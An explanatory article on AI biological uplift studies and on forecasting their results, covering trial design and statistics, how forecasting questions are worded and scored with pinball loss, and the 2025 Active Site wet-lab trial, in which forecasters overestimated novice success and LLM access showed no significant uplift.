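# Forecasting the results of AI biological uplift studies before they are known

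## What is an AI biological uplift study, and why predict its result?

An AI biological uplift study measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on biology tasks. It usually compares people who have a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, with people who have the internet but no LLM. AI developers run and fund these studies because a model that helps a student learn laboratory work could also help someone make a biological weapon. Their safety policies often depend on the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes growing agreement on a "non-expert uplift" threshold, which a model crosses when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, time or resources that a low-skilled attacker would need.

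Some researchers have also asked people to predict the results of these studies in advance. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the main example. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people about a laboratory trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Most expected AI to help far more than it did in the trial.

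### How a trial measures uplift

Uplift is the improvement in people's performance that access to an AI model causes. Suppose that researchers recruit 400 people with no laboratory experience and set them all the same task. Half of them, the internet-only group, can search the web. The other half, the LLM group, can search the web and use LLMs as well. In the internet-only group 20 of 200 people succeed (10%), and in the LLM group 40 of 200 do (20%). The uplift is then 10 percentage points. It is also a risk ratio of 2, which is the success rate in the LLM group divided by the success rate in the internet-only group. (The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the thing counted is usually an illness or a death.)

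Both numbers are needed. A rise from 1% to 2% also has a risk ratio of 2, but it adds only one success per hundred people. A rise from 50% to 60% is again 10 percentage points, but its risk ratio is only 1.2. A risk ratio below 1 means the LLM group did worse. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "uplift" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

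The extra successes count as the effect of AI only if the two groups were otherwise alike. If volunteers chose their own group, the more capable ones might all pick the LLMs. A randomized controlled trial assigns people to groups by chance, so that talent, schooling and motivation balance out on average. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and 15 of the 16 studies they discussed were randomized controlled trials. Even in a randomized trial, participants know which group they are in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. People in the internet-only group may also use AI anyway, and a developer may change its model during the study.

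Before the trial starts, the researchers choose one outcome, called the primary endpoint, as its main test. In a laboratory trial, it might be whether a participant completes a whole series of tasks. They choose it in advance because a trial measures many outcomes, and some will differ between the groups by chance. If the AI has no effect and researchers test 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Other outcomes can still be informative, but they are weaker evidence if the researchers pick them after seeing the data.

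A null result, in which researchers find no statistically significant difference, is easy to misread. In the invented trial, if AI had no effect, luck would put the LLM group 20 or more successes ahead less than one time in a hundred, so the difference is significant by the usual 5% standard. If the trial had only 20 people in each group and the same success rates, the result would be 4 successes against 2, and luck alone would produce a lead at least that large about one time in four. The small trial would have a null result even though the LLM group's success rate was twice the other group's, as in the large trial.

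The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from a risk ratio of about 1.2 to 3.3 for the large trial and from about 0.4 to nearly 10 for the small one. The small trial's data are therefore compatible with a chatbot that halves people's chances and with one that multiplies them ninefold. A trial's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The trial with 400 people would detect a true doubling from 10% to 20% about four times in five, while the trial with 40 people would usually miss it.

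### Attack plans, computer tasks and laboratory work

Uplift studies always measure people, whereas benchmarks are sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to a model on its own. The Frontier Model Forum makes this distinction in its classification of biological safety tests. Uplift studies differ from one another mainly in what participants must produce.

In a red-team uplift study, participants play attackers and write a plan for a biological attack, some with an LLM and some without, and experts grade the plans. The best-known early example is the RAND Corporation's *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND recruited 15 groups of three people, all with internet access and some with a chatbot as well. The grades did not differ significantly between groups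 with and without a chatbot (p = 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least this large 64 times in 100). Walsh quotes RAND's conclusion that LLMs "do not increase the risk" of such an attack, but the result shows only that any effect was too small to detect with so few groups.

Later exercises are larger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports on 527 participants who planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, 139 of them in the biology part. The graders did not know which plans had help from a model. The researchers called a difference "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale. They found no material uplift in biology.

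Researchers still run small exercises, though, and still read too much into them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared plans made with a new model, Beam, to plans made with an existing one, Kimi K3. The report says that the result is not statistically significant and that the sample is small and contains an outlier. It then concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift", a much stronger claim than those facts allow.

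Graded plans have the advantage that they can cover every stage of an attack, including stages that nobody could ethically carry out. But nobody carries out the plans, which Gupta and colleagues name as the most basic limitation of their own study. When an expert gives a plan a 10% chance of success, that number is an untested prediction, so someone who forecasts the result of a red-team exercise is predicting what the experts will predict.

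Written and computer-based tests avoid this, because researchers can check the answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is strong evidence that LLMs help people solve biology problems on a screen, although the comparison was not fully randomized, because ten participants switched between having and not having LLMs in a fixed order. The LLMs working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so a test like this measures both the model's own ability and how well people use it.

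A wet-lab trial, in which people handle biological materials in a laboratory, measures whether they can do the work by hand, which a written test does not. Participants have to find the right instructions, choose materials, use unfamiliar equipment and notice when something has gone wrong. The outcome is a physical product that either meets a standard or fails to. Active Site compares the gap between written tests and laboratory work to the gap between memorizing a driver's manual and driving. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

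Wet-lab trials come closest to answering the question that worries biosecurity experts, but they don't fully answer it. The organisers supply the laboratory and materials and use low-risk stand-ins for anything dangerous, so a trial cannot show whether an attacker could obtain a laboratory or a pathogen. Such trials are also rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the 2025 trial, the public studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer or lasted only a short time. Wet-lab trials also take so long that developers release new models before the results come out.

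### Who the forecasters are and what their numbers mean

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Superforecasters are generalists who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and they need not know any biology. Biosecurity experts study how to prevent accidents and attacks involving dangerous organisms. Virologists study viruses, and many know from experience how often laboratory work fails. It isn't obvious beforehand which kind of knowledge matters most for predicting a trial. Virologists can judge how hard a task is, but may have forgotten what it was like to be a beginner. A superforecaster who knows nothing about the task may still have a good sense of how often new treatments do worse than expected.

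Surveys usually summarize a group's forecasts by the median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order. If seven people forecast success rates of 2%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 60%, the median is 10%. The mean is almost 19%, because the one forecast of 60% pulls it up. Outliers like this have little effect on the median, so readers who see only the median can't tell that they exist. Someone in the middle on one question may also be far from the middle on the next, so "the median forecaster" isn't a particular person with a consistent view of the world.

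A median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree, which is different from how uncertain each of them is. If one forecaster expects a success rate between 9% and 11% and another expects one between 39% and 41%, they disagree, but both are confident. Two others might share a best guess of 20% even though neither would be surprised by anything from 5% to 50%. To measure each person's uncertainty, a survey has to collect quantile forecasts, which give several points of a probability distribution, such as its 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The forecaster believes that the result has a 25% chance of falling below the first number, a 50% chance of falling below the second, and a 75% chance of falling below the third.

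The term "25th percentile" can also describe a group, which makes confusion likely. When Parry and colleagues report a median across forecasters with a 25th and a 75th percentile, the middle half of the forecasters' answers lies between those two numbers. A narrow band means that the forecasters agree, but they may all be wrong, and each of them may still be very unsure.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 100 events and about 20 of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If 50 happen, the stated probabilities were too low. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because an event with a 20% chance will sometimes happen. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who knows only that a fifth of all trials succeed, and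 so gives every trial a 20% chance, will be well calibrated but unable to tell which trials are more likely to succeed.

### Why ask before the result is known

People who learn a result tend to feel they expected it, and in a dispute about AI and biological weapons they also have reasons to say so. After a null result, a sceptic can call the outcome obvious, and someone who had warned of the danger can say that a trial of novices was never likely to find anything. Both may be sincere, but a numerical forecast written down beforehand would show what each of them actually expected.

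Recorded forecasts also show whether a result is surprising. In the invented trial, 10% of participants succeeded without AI and 20% with it. If most informed people had predicted those figures, the trial confirms what they already believed and gives little reason to change policy. If most had predicted no difference, the same result is worrying, and if most had predicted 50% in the LLM group, it is reassuring. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems and took part in the Active Site trial, found recorded predictions "a very useful reference point" for this reason. METR also reports that experts had disagreed about how well novices would manage even without AI. Asking for a separate forecast for the internet-only group reveals that disagreement, which a single question about uplift would hide.

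Forecasts could also help researchers identify which experiments are likely to be informative before spending time and money on them. By METR's account, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Forecasts can be informative even when they are biased. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) compared forecasts with results for 66 research projects and found that people overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect.

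The strongest reason to predict the results of uplift studies is that these predictions can be checked much sooner than forecasts of a catastrophe. Critics complain that the field's central claims cannot be tested, and forecasts of the chance of a catastrophe, which people most want to know, are nearly impossible to check. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 subject-matter experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if LLMs had reached several specified capabilities. The second figure is a conditional forecast, which is a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. The chance of ten years passing without such an epidemic is about 97% if the risk is 0.3% a year, and about 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore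 barely help anyone decide which number was right, even though one risk is five times the other.

A trial gives a result within months, but that result is about laboratory skill, which is a much narrower question than the one people care about, the risk of an outbreak. Estimating that risk from the result takes further judgment about how the two are related. Forecasters can quantify that judgment too, by stating in advance how much each possible result would change their estimate of the risk.

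## How is a study's result turned into a forecasting question and scored?

A forecasting question about a trial must have one correct answer once the data are in. Two careful readers of the same paper could answer "Will AI help novices in the laboratory?" differently, so the question writer must specify what counts as success, who takes part, which models they use and for how long, how to treat the results of people who drop out, and which document will settle the answer.

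### Writing the question

It is safest to ask about an endpoint that the researchers have already registered, because nobody can then pick a more flattering outcome later. Before the Active Site trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their primary endpoint, which was the completion of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a low-risk virus. The question should also cover amendments to the endpoint. After the laboratory work ended, but before they knew which participants were in which group, the researchers cut the virus yield required for success to a fifth of the original figure. The change couldn't favour either group, but anyone forecasting from the original figure would have been predicting the results of a harder task than the one reported.

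Forecasters also need a description of the participants, because "novice" is a broad term. In this trial, it meant adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so a forecaster who pictured the general public would have been mistaken. Group size matters too, because forecasters are predicting the rate that researchers will observe. In a group of 77, one extra success raises the rate by 1.3 percentage points. Even if every participant had a 5% chance of success, luck would typically move the observed rate about 2.5 points above or below 5%.

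"Access to LLMs" is just as ambiguous. The LLM group started in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests. The group got access to GPT-5 in August and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. A forecaster needs to know whether participants will get new models during the study and how much time they will have to use LLMs. In this study, they had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

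A question's answer can depend on whether dropouts are counted. In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. When Hong and colleagues included everyone, 68.8% of the LLM group and 55.3% of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells (p = 0.059). When they included only the 128 people who attended regularly, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The question "Will the LLM group do significantly better at cell culture?" would therefore resolve NO with the dropouts and YES without them. The YES also depends on the researchers' use of one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage in the LLM group. A two-sided test would double the p-value to about 0.05, the usual cutoff for significance.

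The question writer must also specify which estimate will resolve the question, because one paper can contain several. Hong and colleagues found a risk ratio of 0.79 for the primary endpoint. They also combined the tasks in a statistical model, which gave a risk ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task. Someone who had asked for "the uplift reported in the paper" could defend either figure, even though they fall on opposite sides of 1. The writer should also say whether a preprint is enough and what happens if the researchers later correct the result.

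### A loosely worded question

An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the question *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* for Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The question built on two exercises from early 2024, one by RAND and a similar one by OpenAI, neither of which found a statistically significant effect. It would resolve YES if "a similar report" found that participants with LLMs got "far easier access" to pandemic agents than participants without them, NO if such a report found little change, and N/A if no similar report appeared. At one point before the deadline, the market stood at 63%.

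The author sensibly defined "access" as a theoretical plan that experts judged workable, so the question could resolve YES without anyone obtaining a pathogen. It also helped that the author disclosed their job at SecureBio and named two people who would give second opinions if the answer was ambiguous.

But "far easier" has no threshold. A study might find that 20% of plans were workable with an LLM and 14% without one, which is more than "little change" and less than "far easier", and the rules don't cover that case. "A similar report" could also refer to more than one study, and if two disagreed, the conditions for YES and NO would both be met.

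One trader argued that the system card for OpenAI's o1, the safety report published with the model, might already be enough to resolve the question YES. In the passages the trader quoted, experts with PhDs compared the model's answers to questions about biological risk with those of human experts. They judged the answers from an early version, o1-preview, more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. OpenAI also raised its rating of the threat from low to medium, while stating that the models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats.

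On a literal reading, the system card shouldn't count. The question compares participants with and without LLMs, but the evaluation in those passages compared a model's text with an expert's text. The trader also proposed accepting any statistically significant advantage over internet-only groups. That is a lower bar, because a large enough study can find a significant advantage that nobody would call "far easier". Still, the wording was loose enough for the trader to make the case. A price of 63% might have come from people who expected a large effect or from people who expected a lenient judge, so it is weak evidence of what anyone thought LLMs could do.

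A more precise version of the question could have been, "Among randomized trials published between 1 January and 30 June 2025 that compare attack plans written with and without an LLM, will the largest report that blinded experts judged at least twice as large a share of plans workable in the LLM group as in the group without an LLM?" This wording excludes evidence like the o1 system card, even if it is informative. A forecaster who wants that evidence to count can ask a separate question about it.

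Tying a question to an institution's official decision can also give it a clear answer. Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* relied on ASL-3, a risk level that the AI developer Anthropic had defined in its safety policy, and resolved YES on 23 May. But the definition includes systems that "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, which is about as vague as "far easier". Anthropic, rather than the question writer, has to interpret the phrase, so forecasters are partly predicting how the company will apply its own policy.

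### Collecting the forecasts and keeping them sealed

The best time to collect forecasts is after the researchers have fixed the design and before anyone knows how the groups compare. Blinding lengthens that period. In the Active Site trial, participants worked under code names, and two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups before passing them on for testing. Neither the people who tested the samples nor those who analysed the data knew who had used an LLM.

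Even in a blinded trial, staff who test samples can see how many pass in total, though not how many pass in each group. Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, the last month of laboratory work, when staff could already have had some idea of how hard the tasks were. There is no sign that this information reached the forecasters, but a survey run at that stage should exclude the trial's staff and ask all other respondents what they have heard about the trial.

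The wording of the survey also matters, because quantile forecasts are unfamiliar to most people. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as exchange rates. When the survey asked for five quantiles, some people gave lower values for higher quantiles. Software can catch this error by rejecting any 50th percentile lower than the 25th.

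Quantile forecasts were still worth the trouble because they were better at showing who was consistently accurate. When the same people forecast again at the end of the study, the correlation between their accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 for quantile forecasts, but only 0.26 when they had divided 100% among ranges the researchers had chosen.

The forecasts should stay sealed until the results are final. If forecasters can see one another's numbers, later answers may drift towards earlier ones, and 77 forecasts will then contain less information than 77 independent ones. If the trial's staff see them, the forecasts might influence decisions that haven't been made yet, such as where to set a threshold. To prove later that nobody edited the file of forecasts, the organisers can publish its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single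 digit would produce a different string.

### If the study is late or never appears

Six months passed between the last session of the Active Site trial and the date on the paper, and some trials take longer to be published or never are. A question with a deadline therefore needs a rule for studies that have not appeared by then. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a study will find a large effect and a 50% chance that it will appear in time. If a missing study counts as NO and the two chances are independent, the forecaster should answer 40%, which a reader could easily mistake for doubt about the effect. It is better to ask about the result and the publication date separately.

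The usual rule is to void the question if no result has appeared by a final date, as in the N/A clause of the Manifold question. Nobody gains or loses, but the effort of forecasting is wasted. Waiting for a result instead can leave questions open for years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives known outcomes for only 38 of the 172 questions in one of the institute's tournaments.

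Voiding questions about unpublished studies can also distort the forecasting record. Researchers may lose interest in publishing a study that found no effect, and in biosecurity someone may suppress a study because it found a large one. The Active Site trial had an advisory board that weighed the ethical risks of publishing before it authorized the paper. If boards withheld the most alarming results and every question about an unpublished study were voided, forecasters who expected large effects would look less accurate than they were.

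One remedy is for an independent person with access to the data to resolve the question. The organisers could agree in advance that the trial's statistician will send the two success rates to whoever holds the forecasts, whether or not a paper is published. The holder of the forecasts could then publish the scores without the laboratory details, though anyone who knows the forecasts might be able to work out the result from their scores.

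### Why ask for each rate as well as the difference

Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the three tasks, a difference of 21.6 points and a risk ratio of about 2.15. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group succeeded. If the planners had been exactly right about the ratio, the LLM group's rate would have been about 14%, and the difference would have been less than 8 points. A survey that asked only for the difference would then have recorded a large error about AI's effect, although the planners' mistake was about how hard the tasks were.

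A forecast can also be close on the difference between the groups but far off on both rates. A forecaster who expected 50% in the internet-only group and 49% in the LLM group would have predicted a 1-point difference in favour of the internet-only group, close to the actual 1.4 points, while being more than 40 points too high on both rates. An error that large should matter to anyone who wants to know what novices can do in a laboratory, with or without AI.

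Forecasts of the two rates can't replace a forecast of the difference. A forecaster might think the tasks are equally likely to be easy, with rates of 40% and 50%, or hard, with rates of 5% and 15%. This forecaster is very unsure about each rate but certain that the difference will be 10 points. A reader who saw only the separate forecasts couldn't rule out a difference of 45 points or minus 25 points.

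Taking the median across forecasters causes a similar problem, because the difference between two medians can differ from the median difference. If three people forecast 10%, 20% and 40% for the internet-only group and, in the same order, 20%, 50% and 45% for the LLM group, the medians are 20% and 45%, which are 25 percentage points apart. But these people expect differences of 10, 30 and 5 points, with a median of 10.

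Whether the difference will be statistically significant is another question, because the answer depends on the size of the trial. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, with so few successes in the internet-only group, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A forecaster who was certain that LLMs double those odds, and who knew how few people would succeed without them, should therefore have given a significant result a probability of about 36%.

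### Scoring a quantile forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Under a proper scoring rule, people get their best average score by stating what they really believe. The *Scores FAQ* from the forecasting site Metaculus gives an example of a rule that isn't proper, in which people's score is the probability they put on what happened. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely would score 0.68 on average by saying so ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$), but 0.8 by claiming to be certain, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

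For quantile forecasts the standard choice is the pinball loss. If $t$ is the quantile level (0.25 for the 25th percentile), $q$ is the forecast and $y$ is the outcome, the loss is

$$
L_t(q, y) = \begin{cases} t\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1 - t)(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}
$$

A lower loss is better, and a forecast that matches the outcome exactly has a loss of zero. For the 25th percentile, the loss is 0.75 for each point the forecast is too high and 0.25 for each point it is too low. The penalty for being too high is larger because the forecaster has claimed that the outcome will probably be above this number. For the median, both penalties are 0.5 per point, so the loss is half the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

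With these unequal penalties, forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the percentiles they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster slightly raises their reported 25th percentile, $q$. If the outcome is below $q$, the loss grows at a rate of 0.75, and if it is above $q$, the loss shrinks at a rate of 0.25. Let $F(q)$ be the probability the forecaster assigns to the outcome being below $q$. The expected loss then changes at the rate $0.75\,F(q) - 0.25\,(1 - F(q)) = F(q) - 0.25$. It is lowest when $F(q) = 0.25$, which means that $q$ is the 25th percentile the forecaster actually believes. *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) gives the same derivation for any level $t$, with the minimum at $F(q) = t$.

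Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, predict the success rate in the LLM group, and the outcome is 5.2%, as in the Active Site trial.

| Quantile | Anna's forecast | Anna's loss | Ben's forecast | Ben's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 15% | 0.75 × 9.8 = 7.35 | 8% | 0.75 × 2.8 = 2.10 |
| 50th | 27% | 0.50 × 21.8 = 10.90 | 16% | 0.50 × 10.8 = 5.40 |
| 75th | 40% | 0.25 × 34.8 = 8.70 | 28% | 0.25 × 22.8 = 5.70 |
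| Total | | 26.95 | | 13.20 |

Both forecasts were too high at every quantile, but Ben's loss was about half of Anna's. The loss also depends on how confident the forecaster is. If Anna had kept her median of 27% but given quartiles of 26% and 28%, her total loss would have been 32.2, because she would have been more confident in a wrong forecast. If the outcome had been 27%, the loss would have been 0.5 for the narrow forecast and 6.25 for her original one.

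### The Forecasting Research Institute's s-scores

Parry and colleagues ranked their respondents by "s-scores", which they say reward accurate and informative predictions, but they don't give a formula. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by other researchers at the institute, defines the S-score as the pinball loss averaged over the quantiles. Anna's S-score is therefore 26.95 divided by 3, or 8.98, and Ben's is 4.4. Averaging doesn't change who is ahead when everyone gives the same quantiles, but it keeps a survey with five quantiles from producing larger scores just because there are more numbers to add up.

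Combining scores from several questions is harder, because an S-score is in the units of its question. A typical error might be 10 percentage points on a laboratory success rate and a fraction of a point on the annual risk of an epidemic, so a simple average would mostly reflect errors on the success rate. To avoid this, Karvetski and colleagues ranked the forecasters within each question, from 0 for the least accurate to 1 for the most accurate. Ranks can be compared across questions, but they discard the size of an error, so a forecaster who is slightly more accurate than the next gets the same credit as one who is much more accurate.

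In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues instead divided each error by how much the quantity had varied in the past. This works for petrol prices, but not for a new kind of trial, which has no past values. Parry and colleagues used 12 questions with known outcomes but don't explain how they combined them, though the method could affect which forecasters count as their most accurate.

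When success is rare, the pinball loss can only lightly penalize a forecast for being too low. It measures errors in percentage points, and a forecast can't be more than 5.2 points below an outcome of 5.2%, although it can be almost 95 points above it. A forecaster who was sure that nobody would succeed, and put all three quartiles at zero, would have lost only 7.8 in total and easily beaten Ben, even though four people in the LLM group did succeed. A good S-score on a trial like this may therefore reflect general pessimism about novices as much as insight into what LLMs add. The forecaster's score for the internet-only group won't help tell the two apart, because that group's success rate was also close to zero.

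## What did forecasters predict for the 2025 wet-lab trial, and what did it find?

Active Site ran its trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The tasks modelled reverse genetics, the building of a virus from its known genetic sequence. Biosecurity experts worry about this skill because it lets someone make a virus without having a sample of it. Hong and colleagues used only low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so the trial measured whether novices could perform individual steps, not whether they could complete a whole project.

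### What the participants had to do

To meet the primary endpoint, a participant had to complete three core tasks. In cell culture, participants had to thaw human cells and keep them healthy through three rounds of growth. In molecular cloning, they had to work out which of 17 ready-made DNA fragments to join to make two plasmids (small rings of DNA). Both plasmids had to match their target sequences, with only a few kinds of harmless difference allowed. In virus production, they had to put plasmids from the organisers into human cells to make the cells produce adeno-associated virus particles. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this virus as simpler to build than influenza and naturally unable to replicate.

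The trial had two other tasks that did not count towards the primary endpoint. Micropipetting, the accurate measurement of tiny volumes of liquid, was a warm-up. RNA quantification, measuring how much of a particular RNA molecule a sample contains, was an extension.

The organisers told participants what to produce but not how. Everyone had safety training, but nobody taught them to use the equipment. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could work on several tasks at once and attempt each as many times as they liked.

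Participants had to pass micropipetting before they could start any other task, but so few passed at first that Hong and colleagues added an easier threshold on the second day. Anyone who hadn't reached it by day 10 could move on anyway. Only participants who had kept their cells alive could attempt virus production, and RNA quantification didn't open until session 23 of 39. Participants otherwise chose how to spend their time, so a low success rate on one task may partly mean that few people attempted it.

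### How the two groups differed

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to the internet-only group and 77 to the LLM group. All 153 had already taken the same four-hour course on using LLMs. The internet-only group could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the organisers blocked email, messaging apps and all known LLM tools, including AI summaries in search results. The LLM group had the same resources plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Neither group was allowed to study the tasks outside the laboratory.

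The separation between the groups seems to have held. Four people in the internet-only group said afterwards that they had used an AI tool at least once during the study, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Seven others did not answer. In the LLM group, two people withdrew within 48 hours without using a model. Hong and colleagues counted them, like everyone else who dropped out, as not having succeeded.

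The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from, and the trial's endpoint was registered, which left little room for anyone to favour one group. These safeguards were especially important because the trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members might prefer a finding of no uplift. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

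### The investigators' planning assumptions

To decide how many people to recruit for the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that LLMs would raise participants' success rates from 53% to 58% for cell culture, from 58.5% to 85.5% for cloning, and from 42% to 63% for virus production.

The chance of completing all three tasks depends on whether the same people tend to succeed at each. If the tasks were unrelated, the chance in the internet-only group would be $0.53 \times 0.585 \times 0.42$, or 13%. Hong and colleagues assumed instead that people who did well at cell culture would also tend to do well at virus production, with a correlation of 0.40. The chance of succeeding at both of those tasks is then

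$$
0.53 \times 0.42 + 0.40\sqrt{0.53 \times 0.47 \times 0.42 \times 0.58} \approx 0.321
$$

Multiplying by 0.585 for cloning gives the 18.8% they assumed for the internet-only group. (The same arithmetic gives about 39.4% for the LLM group, one percentage point below the 40.4% in their paper.) With 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large between the groups.

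Researchers sometimes plan a study around the smallest effect they would care about, rather than the effect they expect. These planning assumptions seem closer to real expectations, because Hong and colleagues write that the tasks proved considerably harder for novices than "expert consultation and pilot testing suggested".

### When the forecasters answered and what they knew

The Forecasting Research Institute first heard about the trial in August 2025, when the laboratory work was already under way. Parry and colleagues write in their article that they asked forecasters "before the results were in", which is more accurate than the subtitle's "before the study".

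Parry and colleagues don't say when they ran their survey. They told the respondents the result and surveyed them again three months after the first survey. METR (2026) wrote on 19 February that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. If METR was referring to the second survey, the first took place between August and about the middle of November 2025.

Neither Parry and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues say when the investigators learned which participants were in which group, so some forecasts may have come in after unblinding, while the result was still secret. For judging the forecasters, it matters more whether they had heard anything about the result. Their answers suggest they hadn't, because a leak would have pulled the forecasts towards 5%, and most were far above it.

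Parry and colleagues asked respondents to forecast the percentage of novices in each group who would complete all three core tasks. The respondents apparently knew the design, the tasks and the number of participants, because they also had to imagine a repeat of the trial in which only the models had changed. But Parry and colleagues don't reproduce the briefing, so it's hard to tell how much respondents knew about the participants' backgrounds or the models. It's also unclear whether respondents saw the investigators' planning assumptions, which could have raised their forecasts.

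It is also unclear whether the forecasters were assuming the original yield threshold for virus production or the lower one that Hong and colleagues adopted later. Any forecaster who used the original threshold overestimated the novices by more than the difference between the forecast and the result.

### Predicted and actual success

The table gives the success rates for the primary endpoint. The figures for forecasters are medians.

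| | Internet-only group | LLM group |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between 10% and 20% | between 20% and 40% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Investigators' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The ranges for the biosecurity experts in the table are inferred. Parry and colleagues say only that this group's medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists, but they also give medians for combined groups. These were 20% and 40% for biosecurity experts and virologists together, and 10% and 20% for biosecurity experts and superforecasters together. A combined group's median should fall between the medians of the two groups in it, which gives the ranges.

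Every group of forecasters had median predictions that were too high for both arms of the trial, with larger errors for the LLM arm. The medians across all forecasters correspond to about 9 successes in the internet-only arm, which had 5, and about 21 in the LLM arm, which had 4.

The superforecasters' medians correspond to 6 successes without LLMs and 12 with them. They were almost right about novices who had only the internet, and nearly all of their error was in the LLM group. The virologists' medians for the two groups were 10 percentage points apart, close to the superforecasters' 8, but they expected 30% of novices to succeed without AI. Most of their error came from overestimating novices' baseline ability rather than the uplift from LLMs, although the gap between two medians is only a rough guide to the uplift that individual virologists expected.

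Although the investigators had designed the trial and run pilot tests, their assumptions for both groups were further from the result than the overall medians. They had also assumed a larger gap, of about 22 points compared with 15.

### The result for the primary endpoint

The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues' one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.759, so if LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the LLM group about three times in four.

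The registered test was a z-test, which is unreliable when there are very few successes. Before they knew which participants were in which group, Hong and colleagues replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which works for small numbers. The change did not affect the conclusion, because the LLM group had fewer successes and no reasonable test could have shown that it did better.

The interval is so wide that the result is compatible with LLMs seriously reducing people's chances of success or more than doubling them. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better.

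### Success on each task

Hong and colleagues also specified in advance that they would compare success on each of the tasks after micropipetting. The LLM group did better on every task except cloning, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the analysis of all 153 participants.

| Task | Internet-only group | LLM group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 0.329 |
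| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 0.290 |

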